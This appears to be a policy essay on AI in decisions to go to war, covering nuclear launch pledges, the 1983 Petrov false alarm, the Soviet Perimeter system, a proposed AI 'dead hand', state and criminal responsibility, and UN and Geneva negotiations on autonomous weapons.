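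Leaders can also decline to escalate, as they usually have. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 spy plane, killing the Chinese pilot. China held the American crew for more than a week, but the two governments settled the dispute diplomatically. After Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump approved retaliatory strikes, then called them off. The Black Sea collision in 2023 led only to diplomatic protests. Even in 1937, the shots near Beijing became a war only after both governments sent reinforcements.

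The best answer to the flash war argument is that an exchange of fire between machines is not yet a war, and someone still has to choose to continue it. Uncrewed vehicles may even make restraint easier, because losing a drone creates less pressure to retaliate than losing a crew. They may also invite more incidents for the same reason. A pilot who would not ram a crewed aircraft may be willing to harass an uncrewed one, and Wong and colleagues suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones.

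Restraint is harder after deaths, and harder still if leaders believe that whoever strikes next will win. In all these incidents, leaders had at least hours to think, and only one or two aircraft were involved. They might act differently if 30 moves had already sunk several ships and an adviser warned that the enemy's missiles would soon leave their bases.

Automation can also give a government more time to decide how to respond to an attack. A ship that shoots down every incoming missile has no casualties, so its government can spend a day finding out who fired and why. Without the automatic mode, the same attack might have killed 200 sailors and left ministers under pressure to retaliate that night. This argument is strong for interception but does not work for counter-fire, which causes casualties on the other side. Commanders could set a ship's system to intercept missiles automatically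 but require a person to approve any shot at whoever launched them.

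## Human control over nuclear launch decisions

An automatic defence that only shoots down missiles can give ministers a day to think, but a warning of nuclear attack would give them minutes. Governments have also made their firmest promises of human control about nuclear launch. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists statements by seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea.

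Governments probably find this promise easier than others because it requires them to give up little. Leaders took personal control of nuclear weapons long before AI because they feared accidents and disobedient officers. A launch order is also a distinct act that someone can give or refuse, so it is well suited to having a human in the loop. A mistake could also kill millions of people within an hour. A similar promise about conventional weapons would restrict air defences and drones that the same governments are buying.

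Most nuclear scenarios begin with a conventional war that one side is losing. But if a president launched in peacetime because of a false alarm, the launch would be the first use of force. The decision to launch would also be the decision to start the war, even though the president believed the other side had already started it.

### The minutes left to decide

An intercontinental missile takes up to 30 minutes from launch to detonation, according to a 2020 article by Michael Klare, an American writer on defence policy. The usual estimate for a missile launched from a submarine near the coast is 15 minutes or less. Steps other than the decision to launch a response take up much of that time.

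Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's engines within about a minute. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who spent decades studying nuclear command, wrote that the American warning crew then has three minutes to report how confident it is that the attack is real. If the warning looks serious, senior officers and officials join a call with the president, and an officer describes the options. Blair said this briefing might last only 30 seconds. He estimated that missiles would leave their silos about five minutes after the president's decision.

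The table subtracts the time these steps take from the flight time, in minutes. The three minutes for reaching and briefing the president is an assumption, and is optimistic if he is asleep.

| Stage | Missile from Russian territory | Missile from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 15 |
| Satellites detect the launch | −1 | −1 |
| The warning crew assesses it | −3 | −3 |
| Officials reach and brief the president | −3 | −3 |
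| Crews receive the order and launch from silos | −5 | −5 |
| Left for the decision | 18 | 3 |

President Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to respond to a blip on a radar screen. Waiting for a second kind of sensor would leave a president less time to respond. Ground radars cannot detect a distant missile until it rises above their horizon, perhaps ten minutes into its flight, so a president who waited for them would have about 12 minutes instead of 18.

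Klare warns that hypersonic missiles could cut the time for assessment to as little as five minutes. That is plausible for a weapon launched from nearby, but less so for one launched from another continent. Satellites can detect the rocket that launches a long-range hypersonic glider, and the glider does not arrive much sooner than an ordinary warhead. However, it flies lower, so radars detect it later, and it can change course. The president might therefore have to decide without radar confirmation.

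An American president can retaliate without meeting any of these deadlines, because submarines at sea would survive the attack and could fire hours or days later. The deadlines matter if he wants to launch the silo missiles before the attack destroys them, or if he expects to be killed or cut off from his forces. The time pressure is therefore partly a result of policy, and a government could reduce it by deciding not to launch on warning alone.

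China has planned to absorb a nuclear attack before replying, but this may be changing. In December 2025 the Pentagon repeated its claim that China is working towards an "early warning counterstrike", in which it would launch its missiles before the enemy's first warheads exploded. The Arms Control Association notes that China's own white paper stops short of confirming this. The Pentagon also disclosed that China had fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in a test in December 2024. If the Pentagon is right, a Chinese leader will have about as little time to decide as an American one, and the quality of the warning will matter more than before.

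### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet computers indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm, although the system rated the warning as highly reliable. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not trust the new satellite system, and that ground radars had detected nothing. He also admitted that he had been far from sure. Soviet investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for rocket engines.

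Three weeks before the alarm, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Soviet leaders feared an American surprise attack, so they were more likely to believe a warning of one. Because Petrov doubted the alarm, it did not reach them as a confirmed attack.

Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might well have waited for radar data, so the common claim that he prevented a nuclear war may be too strong. But his case does show that human judgment can make a difference at the warning and assessment steps, where he worked, several levels below the leader. The Soviet Union could have replaced him with software without breaking a rule that only the head of state may order a launch.

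People also cause false alarms. In November 1979 a training scenario ran on live American warning computers and appeared to show a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no attack. In both 1979 and 1983, someone had a second source of evidence and a reason to use it. Better software might help, for example by recognising a reflection that an older program mistakes for a launch. But a program can learn to do this only if its designers have examples of such reflections, and in 1983 they had not anticipated the problem.

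### What each pledge covers

In spring 2024 an American arms control official said the United States would welcome a promise from China and Russia like the one it had made with Britain and France. Both have since made statements, but the wording differs in ways that would matter to an officer in Petrov's position. The table gives the main texts, mostly as the Arms Control Association quotes them.

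| Text | What must stay under human control | Does it cover warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|
| British AI strategy, June 2022 | "Human political control of our nuclear weapons" | Not expressly |
| British, French and American paper, August 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes, if the action is "critical" |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | The same actions, for decisions "by the President" to start or end nuclear use | Yes, if the action is "critical" |
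| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| US defence authorisation act, December 2024 | "Positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions | No |
| General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Probably |
| Russian report to the nuclear treaty conference, 2026 | Human judgment has "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
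| US report to the same conference, May 2026 | "Informing and executing the President's decisions", in all cases | Yes |

"Informing" is the most important word in the table because a pledge that includes it covers at least some of what happens before the leader decides. A government whose pledge omits the word could automate the whole path from satellite to briefing and still keep its promise as long as a person gave the order, which is all that President Biden and President Xi promised. India went no further when it told the UN in October 2026 that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons, as reported in News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*.

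Even the wider pledges do not define which actions are "critical" or what a human in the loop must do about a warning. An officer who reads a computer's conclusion aloud to the president and one who checks it against an independent sensor are both in the loop, but only the second is likely to catch a false alarm. An officer who has three minutes to act, and whose program has been right every day for years, may do little more than read out its conclusion. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that experts also fear corrupted data could "poison" the process. Everyone in the chain might then do their job properly and still pass on false information.

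Unlike the others, Britain's phrase "human political control" suggests that elected politicians, not just officers, must stay in charge. France mentioned the 2022 paper again in its report to the 2026 conference. Pakistan supports the principle and endorsed the Seoul blueprint of 2024, which repeats the wording of the 2022 paper. Neither China nor India has endorsed the declarations from the series of summits that produced the blueprint, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026).

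Russia's sentence describes what Russia says it already does. "Decisive" is also weaker than "exclusive", because it would allow an automated system to carry out most of the process as long as human judgment determined the outcome. Russia does not say at which step that judgment must be made.

Little is known about whether any of these governments has changed its practice. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) claims that nuclear-armed states are rapidly bringing AI into their nuclear operations, but the systems are secret. The association also says the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to put the principle into effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (19 November 2026) says it is unclear whether the United States and China have taken any steps in line with the Biden-Xi statement.

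On that same day Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed the 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) lists points from the text, including fuel supplies, UN reform and international courts, but not human control of nuclear weapons. All three governments had already made some version of that promise, so it would have been easy to repeat.

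### The vote at the United Nations

Mexico and other states proposed the first General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to voluntarily tell other states how they carry out those policies.

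The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations record lists six nuclear-armed states among the nine opponents: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, notes that China, India and Pakistan abstained. No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution, although seven say they accept the principle of human control over nuclear launch decisions.

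France explained why it, Britain and the United States opposed the resolution. According to France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The three governments then repeated their 2022 pledge. Their complaint is accurate, because the resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as verifying that a state has given up its weapons. It does not mention that AI might make warning more reliable. Still, this is a weak reason to oppose a resolution whose main demand they say they already meet.

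The scope of the resolution may have worried them more. It covers entire systems, whereas their pledge covers actions they consider critical, and it calls for openness about arrangements that nuclear states keep secret. This is an inference, since they did not give these reasons. The American warning about a "global governance regime", often quoted in reports of the vote, was about a separate resolution on military AI in general.

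Russia's objection to the term "meaningful human control" would apply here too, since the nuclear resolution does not define "human control and oversight" either.

General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, even those that vote for them. Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* reports that the 75 states at a conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons made a similar appeal in December 2026, but the nuclear powers did not attend.

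### What binds the United States now

In October 2024, President Biden set out rules for AI in national security in his *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25). A framework issued with it barred agencies from certain uses of AI, including removing a human from the loop for actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions.

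On 5 June 2026, President Trump's NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". On any ordinary reading, this includes the framework, so its nuclear rule no longer binds agencies. The White House text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons or replace the rule. It orders a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues", due by early September, which could contain a new nuclear rule without the public knowing.

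The act of Congress remains in force, because a president cannot rescind a statute. In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared as American policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of human action in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. The wording is weaker than the framework's, because it is a statement of policy with no penalty, uses "should", and protects only the execution of a decision. Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed the law but reads it as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications (*U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*).

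The Pentagon's own nuclear guidance may also remain in force. The 2022 posture review and the 2024 planning guidance both provide for a human in the loop, and neither depended on NSM-25. But they are Biden's policies, and a president can replace nuclear guidance in secret. The Trump administration has not published its own posture review. The United States told the 2026 nuclear treaty conference that its latest published nuclear policies could be found in that year's National Defense Strategy and National Security Strategy.

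In its May 2026 report to that conference, the American administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. This is the newest explicit statement, and it is slightly stronger than the 2022 wording because it drops the word "critical". However, it is a political assurance to other states, not an order to American agencies, and NSPM-11 followed it within weeks.

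The administration probably did not change its mind about machines launching nuclear weapons in those few weeks. NSPM-11 was meant to speed up AI adoption generally, and whoever wrote the rescission may not have had the nuclear rule in mind. Launch procedures that require people to authenticate and carry out orders are also much older than the framework. Losing the framework matters more for warning, because it covered what informs the president and applied to intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. No statute does that, so an American rule now depends on guidance that the public cannot see or that Trump can change alone. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would bar machines from deciding to launch, but it would not fill this gap.

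### Retaliation without the leader

Leaders have long worried that an enemy might kill them before they could order retaliation. The United States dealt with this by giving officers authority in advance to use nuclear weapons, a practice called predelegation. President Eisenhower approved such instructions in the late 1950s, and Kennedy and Johnson kept them in some form.

By 1968 Johnson's advisers had found a serious flaw in the instructions. Declassified papers published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, show that if the president was dead or missing, the instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one of them had attacked. Johnson approved changes. The flaw had remained for years because nobody had to use the instructions, and faulty conditions written into software could go uncorrected for the same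 reason. An officer following the old orders might at least have questioned an attack on a country that had done nothing.

Each new British prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the submarines that carry the country's nuclear missiles, to be opened if an attack has destroyed the British government. In them, the prime minister can order retaliation, forbid it or leave the decision to the commander. Before opening the letter, a commander reportedly checks, among other things, whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

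Predelegating launch authority to officers is compatible with most of the pledges of human control, because the officers are human. It fits less well with the American wording on decisions "by the President", since an officer would be making the decision. Public texts do not show whether any American officer has such authority today.

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often known in the West as the "Dead Hand", which became operational in the mid-1980s. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers, above all Valery Yarynich, whom the journalist David Hoffman interviewed for his book *The Dead Hand* (2009). In their account, it works roughly as follows:

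1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checks whether it can still communicate with the high command.
4. If there have been explosions and the high command is silent, authority passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If they decide to go ahead, they launch special rockets that fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

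Perimeter is semi-automatic by this account and by Klare's. Soviet planners considered a version with no one in the bunker and rejected it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said that Perimeter was still on duty. Nobody outside Russia has been able to confirm how it works now, whether people still make the final decision, or whether Russia has added AI to it.

Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely. A Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait instead of launching at once, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. This is a good argument, and it would have applied to a night like Petrov's. The argument depends on the system waiting for actual explosions, a signal that clouds cannot produce. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so the system could do little to discourage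 an American attack.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American nuclear specialists, argued in War on the Rocks in August 2019 that the United States might need such a system too. They wrote that new weapons were shortening the time between detection and impact so much that the existing command system might not act fast enough. They proposed an AI-based system, quoted by Klare, "with predetermined response decisions, that detects, decides, and directs strategic forces".

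Lowther and McGiffin's concern about deterrence is reasonable. In a crisis, an enemy may be tempted to strike quickly if it believes it could kill the president and cut communications before anyone gave an order. A response that did not depend on the president's survival would remove that temptation. Lowther and McGiffin could also say that people would still be in control, because the president would approve the responses beforehand, with time to think, rather than in three minutes at night.

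The system Lowther and McGiffin propose would go further than the Soviet Perimeter system. Perimeter acts only after it detects explosions and, as far as anyone knows, leaves the launch decision to an officer. Their system would have to act within the warning time, so it would rely on sensors that have been wrong before. They describe it as also making the launch decision, which the American pledges reserve for people.

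Klare objects that such technology can malfunction in ways that are hard to predict, and that an enemy can deceive it. He also argues that software cannot judge intent or context as an analyst can, so it may not be able to tell a bluff or a routine troop rotation from preparations for an attack. Finally, he warns that officers who choose its training scenarios tend to plan for the worst, and that the program would learn this habit. AI has improved greatly since he wrote this in 2020, so the objection about context is now weaker. The others still hold, and Payne's simulated crises give little reason to trust newer models with the decision.

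The idea of giving AI control over nuclear launches found little support in the Pentagon. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran its AI centre and wanted to use AI almost everywhere else, said in September 2019 that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would hesitate to use it.

Testing is an even harder problem. Suppose the government would accept a false launch no more often than once in 1,000 years. The system would have to run for about 3,000 years without a false launch to show with 95 percent confidence that it met this standard. The rule of thumb is to divide three by the acceptable yearly rate. Engineers could run simulations much faster, but simulations contain only the situations that somebody thought of.

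The United States and the Soviet Union or Russia have together operated missile warning systems for about 130 country-years without a false launch. By the same rule, this shows only that the rate of false launches is probably below about 2 percent a year, a limit too high to prove that people are safe enough. The better argument for keeping people in the decision is that in known cases, including 1979 and 1983, they noticed that something was wrong with the machines.

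Governments can also deal with short warning times without automation. The United States can rely on its submarines, and on communications that would survive a first strike, so that a president can wait before deciding. Klare suggests that China, Russia and the United States limit or ban hypersonic missiles and other weapons that leave only minutes for a decision. Governments could also remove one source of false alarms by notifying one another before they test missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has proposed such notifications among the five permanent members of the Security Council, but they have not agreed. China reportedly gave the United States little notice before it test-fired a missile from a submarine on 6 July 2026.

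## Legal responsibility and international commitments

Under international law, a state that starts an unlawful war is responsible for it, and the leaders who chose the war can, in principle, go to prison. States wrote these rules with human decisions in mind. The rules work fairly well when a machine fires by itself, but less well when a leader believed a machine's mistaken report.

### What the state answers for

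The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules on state responsibility in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as customary law. A state is responsible for conduct that is legally attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Everything its organs do in an official capacity is attributable to it, from the president's decisions to the acts of a private soldier, even one who disobeyed orders. A drone boat is naval equipment, so the state is responsible for its fire as it would be for a sailor's, even if nobody ordered the shot.

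A state is legally responsible for a private company's conduct only if it instructed, directed or controlled that conduct, or later adopted it as its own. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry's network without anyone in the US government knowing, the United States would probably not have attacked China in the legal sense. China could still complain that the US government had failed to prevent the harm.

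It is less clear whether a mistaken use of force breaches the UN Charter, and Deeks calls the law on this "nascent". She considers three kinds of error described in Erskine's report: a badly trained system, a system whose data another state has poisoned, and two AI systems that interact in ways nobody intended. She thinks these errors would probably make a resort to force unlawful unless the mistake was honest and objectively reasonable, or another recognised excuse applied.

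The International Court of Justice appears to take a stricter view. In 2003 it considered American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, which the United States had justified as self-defence after a missile hit one ship and a mine damaged another. The court found that the United States had not proved Iran was responsible, and added that the test of necessity is objective and leaves the attacking state no discretion. On that view, a government that attacks because of a false alarm has broken the law, even if its software was good.

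If reasonable mistakes excuse a state, its government would have to show that relying on the system was reasonable. It would need evidence of the system's error rates and of what people did to check the alarm. In the earlier example, where the warning system had a 9 percent chance of being right, a government that struck first on the alarm alone could hardly claim to have acted reasonably.

A reported near miss shows how much can depend on this standard. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, relays a CNN story about the conflict with Iran. An intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to process information on a Chinese cargo ship. The resulting report claimed the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled for a boarding when a senior analyst reread the report and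 found it baseless. CNN cited four sources, but the Pentagon declined to comment and China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the matter.

A state at war may stop and search a neutral merchant ship if it reasonably suspects contraband. Whether the boarding was legal would therefore have depended on whether officers could reasonably trust the chatbot's report. The American case would have been weak, since one careful reading was apparently enough to discredit the report.

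A government might also plead force majeure, an excuse for events beyond a state's control that make it impossible to comply with the law. The excuse fails if the state took on the risk, as it arguably does when it switches on a system that can counter-attack without approval. The plea might be stronger if the system's data had been poisoned, but the government would probably have to show that it had protected the data properly. Deeks therefore advises defence ministries to guard against poisoning and to write contracts that let them see a supplier's data and training methods.

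A state responsible for unlawful conduct must stop it and make reparation, but forcing a powerful state to do either is hard. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and a permanent member of the Security Council can veto action against itself. Even when a case goes ahead, the process is slow. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda in 1999 for invading it, and the court did not set compensation, at $325 million, until 2022.

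Governments often settle without admitting fault. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Deeks suspects that adversaries forgive human errors more readily than machine errors, so an apology that blamed software might do less to calm a crisis.

### When a leader can be guilty of aggression

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to plan, prepare, initiate or execute an act of aggression. The crime applies only to people who can effectively control or direct a state's political or military action. The act must also be a manifest violation of the UN Charter by its character, gravity and scale, which excludes most border incidents. The court has had jurisdiction over aggression since July 2018 and has not yet tried anyone for it.

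Prosecutors must show that the leader knew the facts that made the use of force unlawful, but they need not show that the leader knew the law. The requirement to prove knowledge of the facts matters a great deal if software supplied them. Suppose a president orders a strike because a warning system falsely reports that a neighbour is about to launch missiles. If he sincerely believed the report, he did not know that there was no attack to repel, and a court would probably acquit him. His failure to ask how often the system was wrong would make little difference, because carelessness is not enough for a conviction.

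A leader could exploit this by having staff rephrase a question until the program predicted an attack, then citing the prediction as his reason for war. But the staff who did this would be witnesses, and a record of the earlier answers would be strong evidence that he did not believe the last one. Leaders have long been able to seek favorable intelligence in the same way, and software makes it quicker and, if somebody keeps the records, easier to prove.

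If a machine fires first, it is possible that no one has committed the crime of aggression. A defence minister who approved an automatic response to incoming missiles did not plan an act of aggression. Neither the officer who chose the settings nor the engineer who wrote the code directs the state, as the crime requires. The exchange of fire may also be too small to qualify. Criminal responsibility would more likely arise from what the leadership decided next. If it learned that its own system had fired by mistake and used the incident as a pretext to invade, it would be starting a war with full knowledge of the facts.

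The United States, Russia, China and Israel do not belong to the International Criminal Court, which cannot try their nationals for aggression unless the UN Security Council refers the case. Ukraine and the Council of Europe agreed in June 2025 to create a special tribunal for Russia's aggression, partly because of this limit.

### Proxy responsibility

Mitja Sienknecht, a political scientist at the European University Viadrina in Germany, worries about a "responsibility gap", in which no human is clearly responsible for a decision a machine has made. A machine cannot be morally or legally responsible, even if it directly caused the outcome. In Erskine's report, Sienknecht proposes "proxy responsibility", under which people are indirectly responsible for what the machine did.

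To make this work, she wants each state to set up an AI department that advises everyone involved in a decision on the use of force. It would bring together decision-makers, developers, lawyers, ethicists, technical experts and members of civil society. It would be part of the military, with strong links to politics, law and the economy, and would also provide democratic oversight.

Such a department could be useful before a crisis. In a separate contribution, Sienknecht, Maurice Chiodo and Dennis Müller divide the people behind an AI system into developers, users and the "integrators" who fit it into an organisation. They argue that governments often overlook the integrators. In the Minab case, staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, but its supplier did not think that was its job. Someone responsible for integration could have discovered the misunderstanding before the war.

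An adviser cannot take responsibility for a decision he has no power to make. If the department approved a system that then misled the cabinet, ministers could blame the department, the department could reply that it only advised, and the public still would not know who was responsible. The public would have more officials to question, but the leader would find it easier to avoid blame. A department inside the military structure would also struggle to oversee the military independently.

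Erskine holds that responsibility for going to war stays with political and military leaders and the relevant executive and legislative bodies, and that AI advice "neither redirects nor dilutes" it. She fears that software will create the illusion that it can bear this responsibility, and she wants governments to state explicitly that it can't. She also wants designers to build in reminders of the software's limits and avoid making it seem human.

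Erskine is right about who should answer for a war but, as Sienknecht points out, a prime minister who accepts full responsibility after a disaster may in practice be unable to explain what went wrong. The two positions are compatible if the leader remains responsible for the decision and the department has a duty to test systems, keep records and explain failures.

### What legislatures and the public can review

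In October 2002, American intelligence agencies gave Congress an estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau recorded its dissent in the document. The estimate was wrong, and Congress authorised the war. But legislators who read the estimate could see which agency disagreed and could question its analysts.

An AI-based estimate may contain no such dissent. A committee might receive a probability and a summary without learning which evidence mattered most or what answer a slightly different question would have produced. Sarah Logan, another contributor to Erskine's report, points out that intelligence agencies cannot easily inspect the data behind a commercial language model. The committees that oversee them would have the same difficulty. The company may withhold information as a trade secret, and the government may withhold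 it on national security grounds.

Relying on AI assessments would also make it harder to review a decision to go to war afterwards. Britain's Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016, 13 years after the invasion, read the documents and questioned the people who wrote them. A similar inquiry into an AI assessment would need the exact version of the model, the data it used and the questions officials asked. Because companies retire models within a year or two, much of this could disappear unless a law required somebody to keep it.

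Better technical explanations would solve only part of the problem. Osonde Osoba argues in the same report that they will not settle concerns about accountability, and Bianca Baggiarini wants social and political openness to accompany any effort at technical transparency. A legislature can judge a good deal without understanding a neural network. It can ask who relied on the system's output, whether human analysts made their own estimate first, what errors the system had made before, and whether ministers considered not fighting.

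Osoba also warns that slow oversight could weaken deterrence if it delayed a state's response to an attack. This concern is reasonable when missiles are in flight, but a government that spends months planning a war has time to answer questions.

Public opinion puts some pressure on governments, mostly over weapons. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, the United States, France and Britain, about six military uses of AI that differed in lethality and human control. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Respondents were fairly permissive about the other uses, and those who thought AI was generally beneficial were much more supportive of its military uses.

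These results suggest that a government could lose public support by deploying weapons that kill without human approval. They give less reason to expect protests about software that advises leaders on whether to go to war, because none of the six uses was specifically about such advice and few people would ever learn that a leader had received it.

### Declarations, summits and resolutions

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024. The endorsing states agreed that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses, that staff should learn the limits of their systems, and that people should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves unexpectedly. The declaration covers decision support as well as weapons, so it applies to software a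 defence ministry uses to prepare for war. But it is not legally binding, it covers military organisations and not cabinets or civilian intelligence agencies, and it has no rule on who decides to go to war.

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. The 2024 summit in Seoul produced the blueprint whose references to escalation and the UN Charter come closest to addressing the resort to force. Support fell at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, where only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the final document. Neither the United States nor China endorsed it.

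In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on military AI in general. Member states affirmed that international law, which includes the UN Charter's rules on going to war, applies to AI throughout its life cycle, and they asked the Secretary-General to collect views. Erskine's project submitted its report to that process, so the UN has at least received the argument for covering the resort to force. The United States voted for the 2024 resolution but opposed a follow-up in 2025.

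| Commitment | Does it cover starting a war? | Who must keep control? | Whom does it bind? | What does it leave out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration (2023) | Not expressly, though it covers decision support | A responsible human chain of command | Nobody legally | Leaders and civilian intelligence agencies |
| REAIM blueprint (2024) | Partly, through references to escalation and the Charter | Humans, of no stated rank | Nobody legally | Any procedure for deciding on war |
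| General Assembly resolution 79/239 (2024) | Only by affirming that existing law applies | Nobody specific | Nobody legally | Any new rule on the decision |
| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | No; they cover how weapons select and engage targets | Still under negotiation | Nobody yet | Software that only advises |

Erskine suggests that states draft "supplementary responsibilities of restraint" to govern their use of AI in judging whether a war is permissible. Jenny Davis, a sociologist in the same project, would go further and prohibit the automation of decisions to resort to force. Many governments could accept Davis's rule for a formal decision to go to war, because none is known to want a machine to make it. They would probably disagree over whether automatic counter-fire counts as self-defence or as a resort to force.

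### Two more years in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 they agreed on guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal.

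In September 2026, the convention's expert group finished a report in which it agreed on elements of a possible instrument. It did not settle whether the instrument would be a treaty or voluntary guidance. The Seventh Review Conference then met from 16 November until early on 21 November to decide what to do with these elements. According to A News, a Turkish broadcaster, procedural disputes prevented the states from formally reviewing the convention. The states gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028, after which it is to recommend a legal form for the instrument.

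The new mandate concerns how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. A treaty along these lines would not regulate the decision to start a war, but it could make an accidental war less likely, because a ban on weapons that people cannot control would cover some of those most likely to fire without authorization.

The United States proposed five more years of work on a non-binding instrument. It argues that humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, that states can update voluntary rules faster as technology changes, and that a treaty would create separate rules for the states that ratified it. American diplomats also say autonomy can reduce civilian harm by making weapons more accurate.

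The argument about separate rules has some merit. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states began to leave it because they feared Russia. But governments can abandon voluntary rules even more easily. President Trump ended Biden's restrictions on AI in national security with a memorandum that took effect the day he signed it.

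Russia also holds that existing law is sufficient, and it wants each state to choose its own form of human control. It has less to lose from delay than the states asking for a treaty, because it already uses autonomous drones in Ukraine. China is between the two sides: it has proposed a treaty ban on "unacceptable" weapons, but defines them so narrowly that the ban would require very little of China. It also prefers the UN as the main forum for AI governance, a view its foreign ministry repeated in September, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

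The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that supported a treaty during the conference. It wants to ban weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. In a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate. The three groups fear unlawful killings, biased algorithms and a loss of accountability, and argue that states must act before the weapons become entrenched in military practice.

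Because the negotiations run by consensus, opponents of binding rules are in a strong position. Mother Jones names the United States, Israel and Russia among the arms-producing states that objected to adopting such rules quickly. Supporters could move the negotiations to the General Assembly, where 163 states backed a call in October to negotiate an instrument. They would then get a treaty sooner, but probably without the countries whose weapons worry them most. The mine ban influenced some states that stayed outside it, but most of those states did not expect mines to decide a war against a great power.

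Soldiers may be more open to regulation than their governments. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges for Erskine's project and found that their trust in AI depended partly on oversight, particularly international regulation. This is some evidence against the common claim that regulation would only hinder armed forces.

### Checking a promise about software

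Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether a drone boat needs an operator's permission to fire. Even if an inspector could check the setting, a technician could change it afterwards. No government would let a rival's experts study the code, because they could learn how to defeat the weapon. A promise about AI advice to leaders is even harder to check, because it concerns what happens in a secret meeting.

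Governments would also have a reason to cheat if they thought autonomous weapons won battles. Each would suspect the others of cheating, and none could prove that it was complying. A treaty that relied on inspecting software would therefore probably fail, but governments could check other things.

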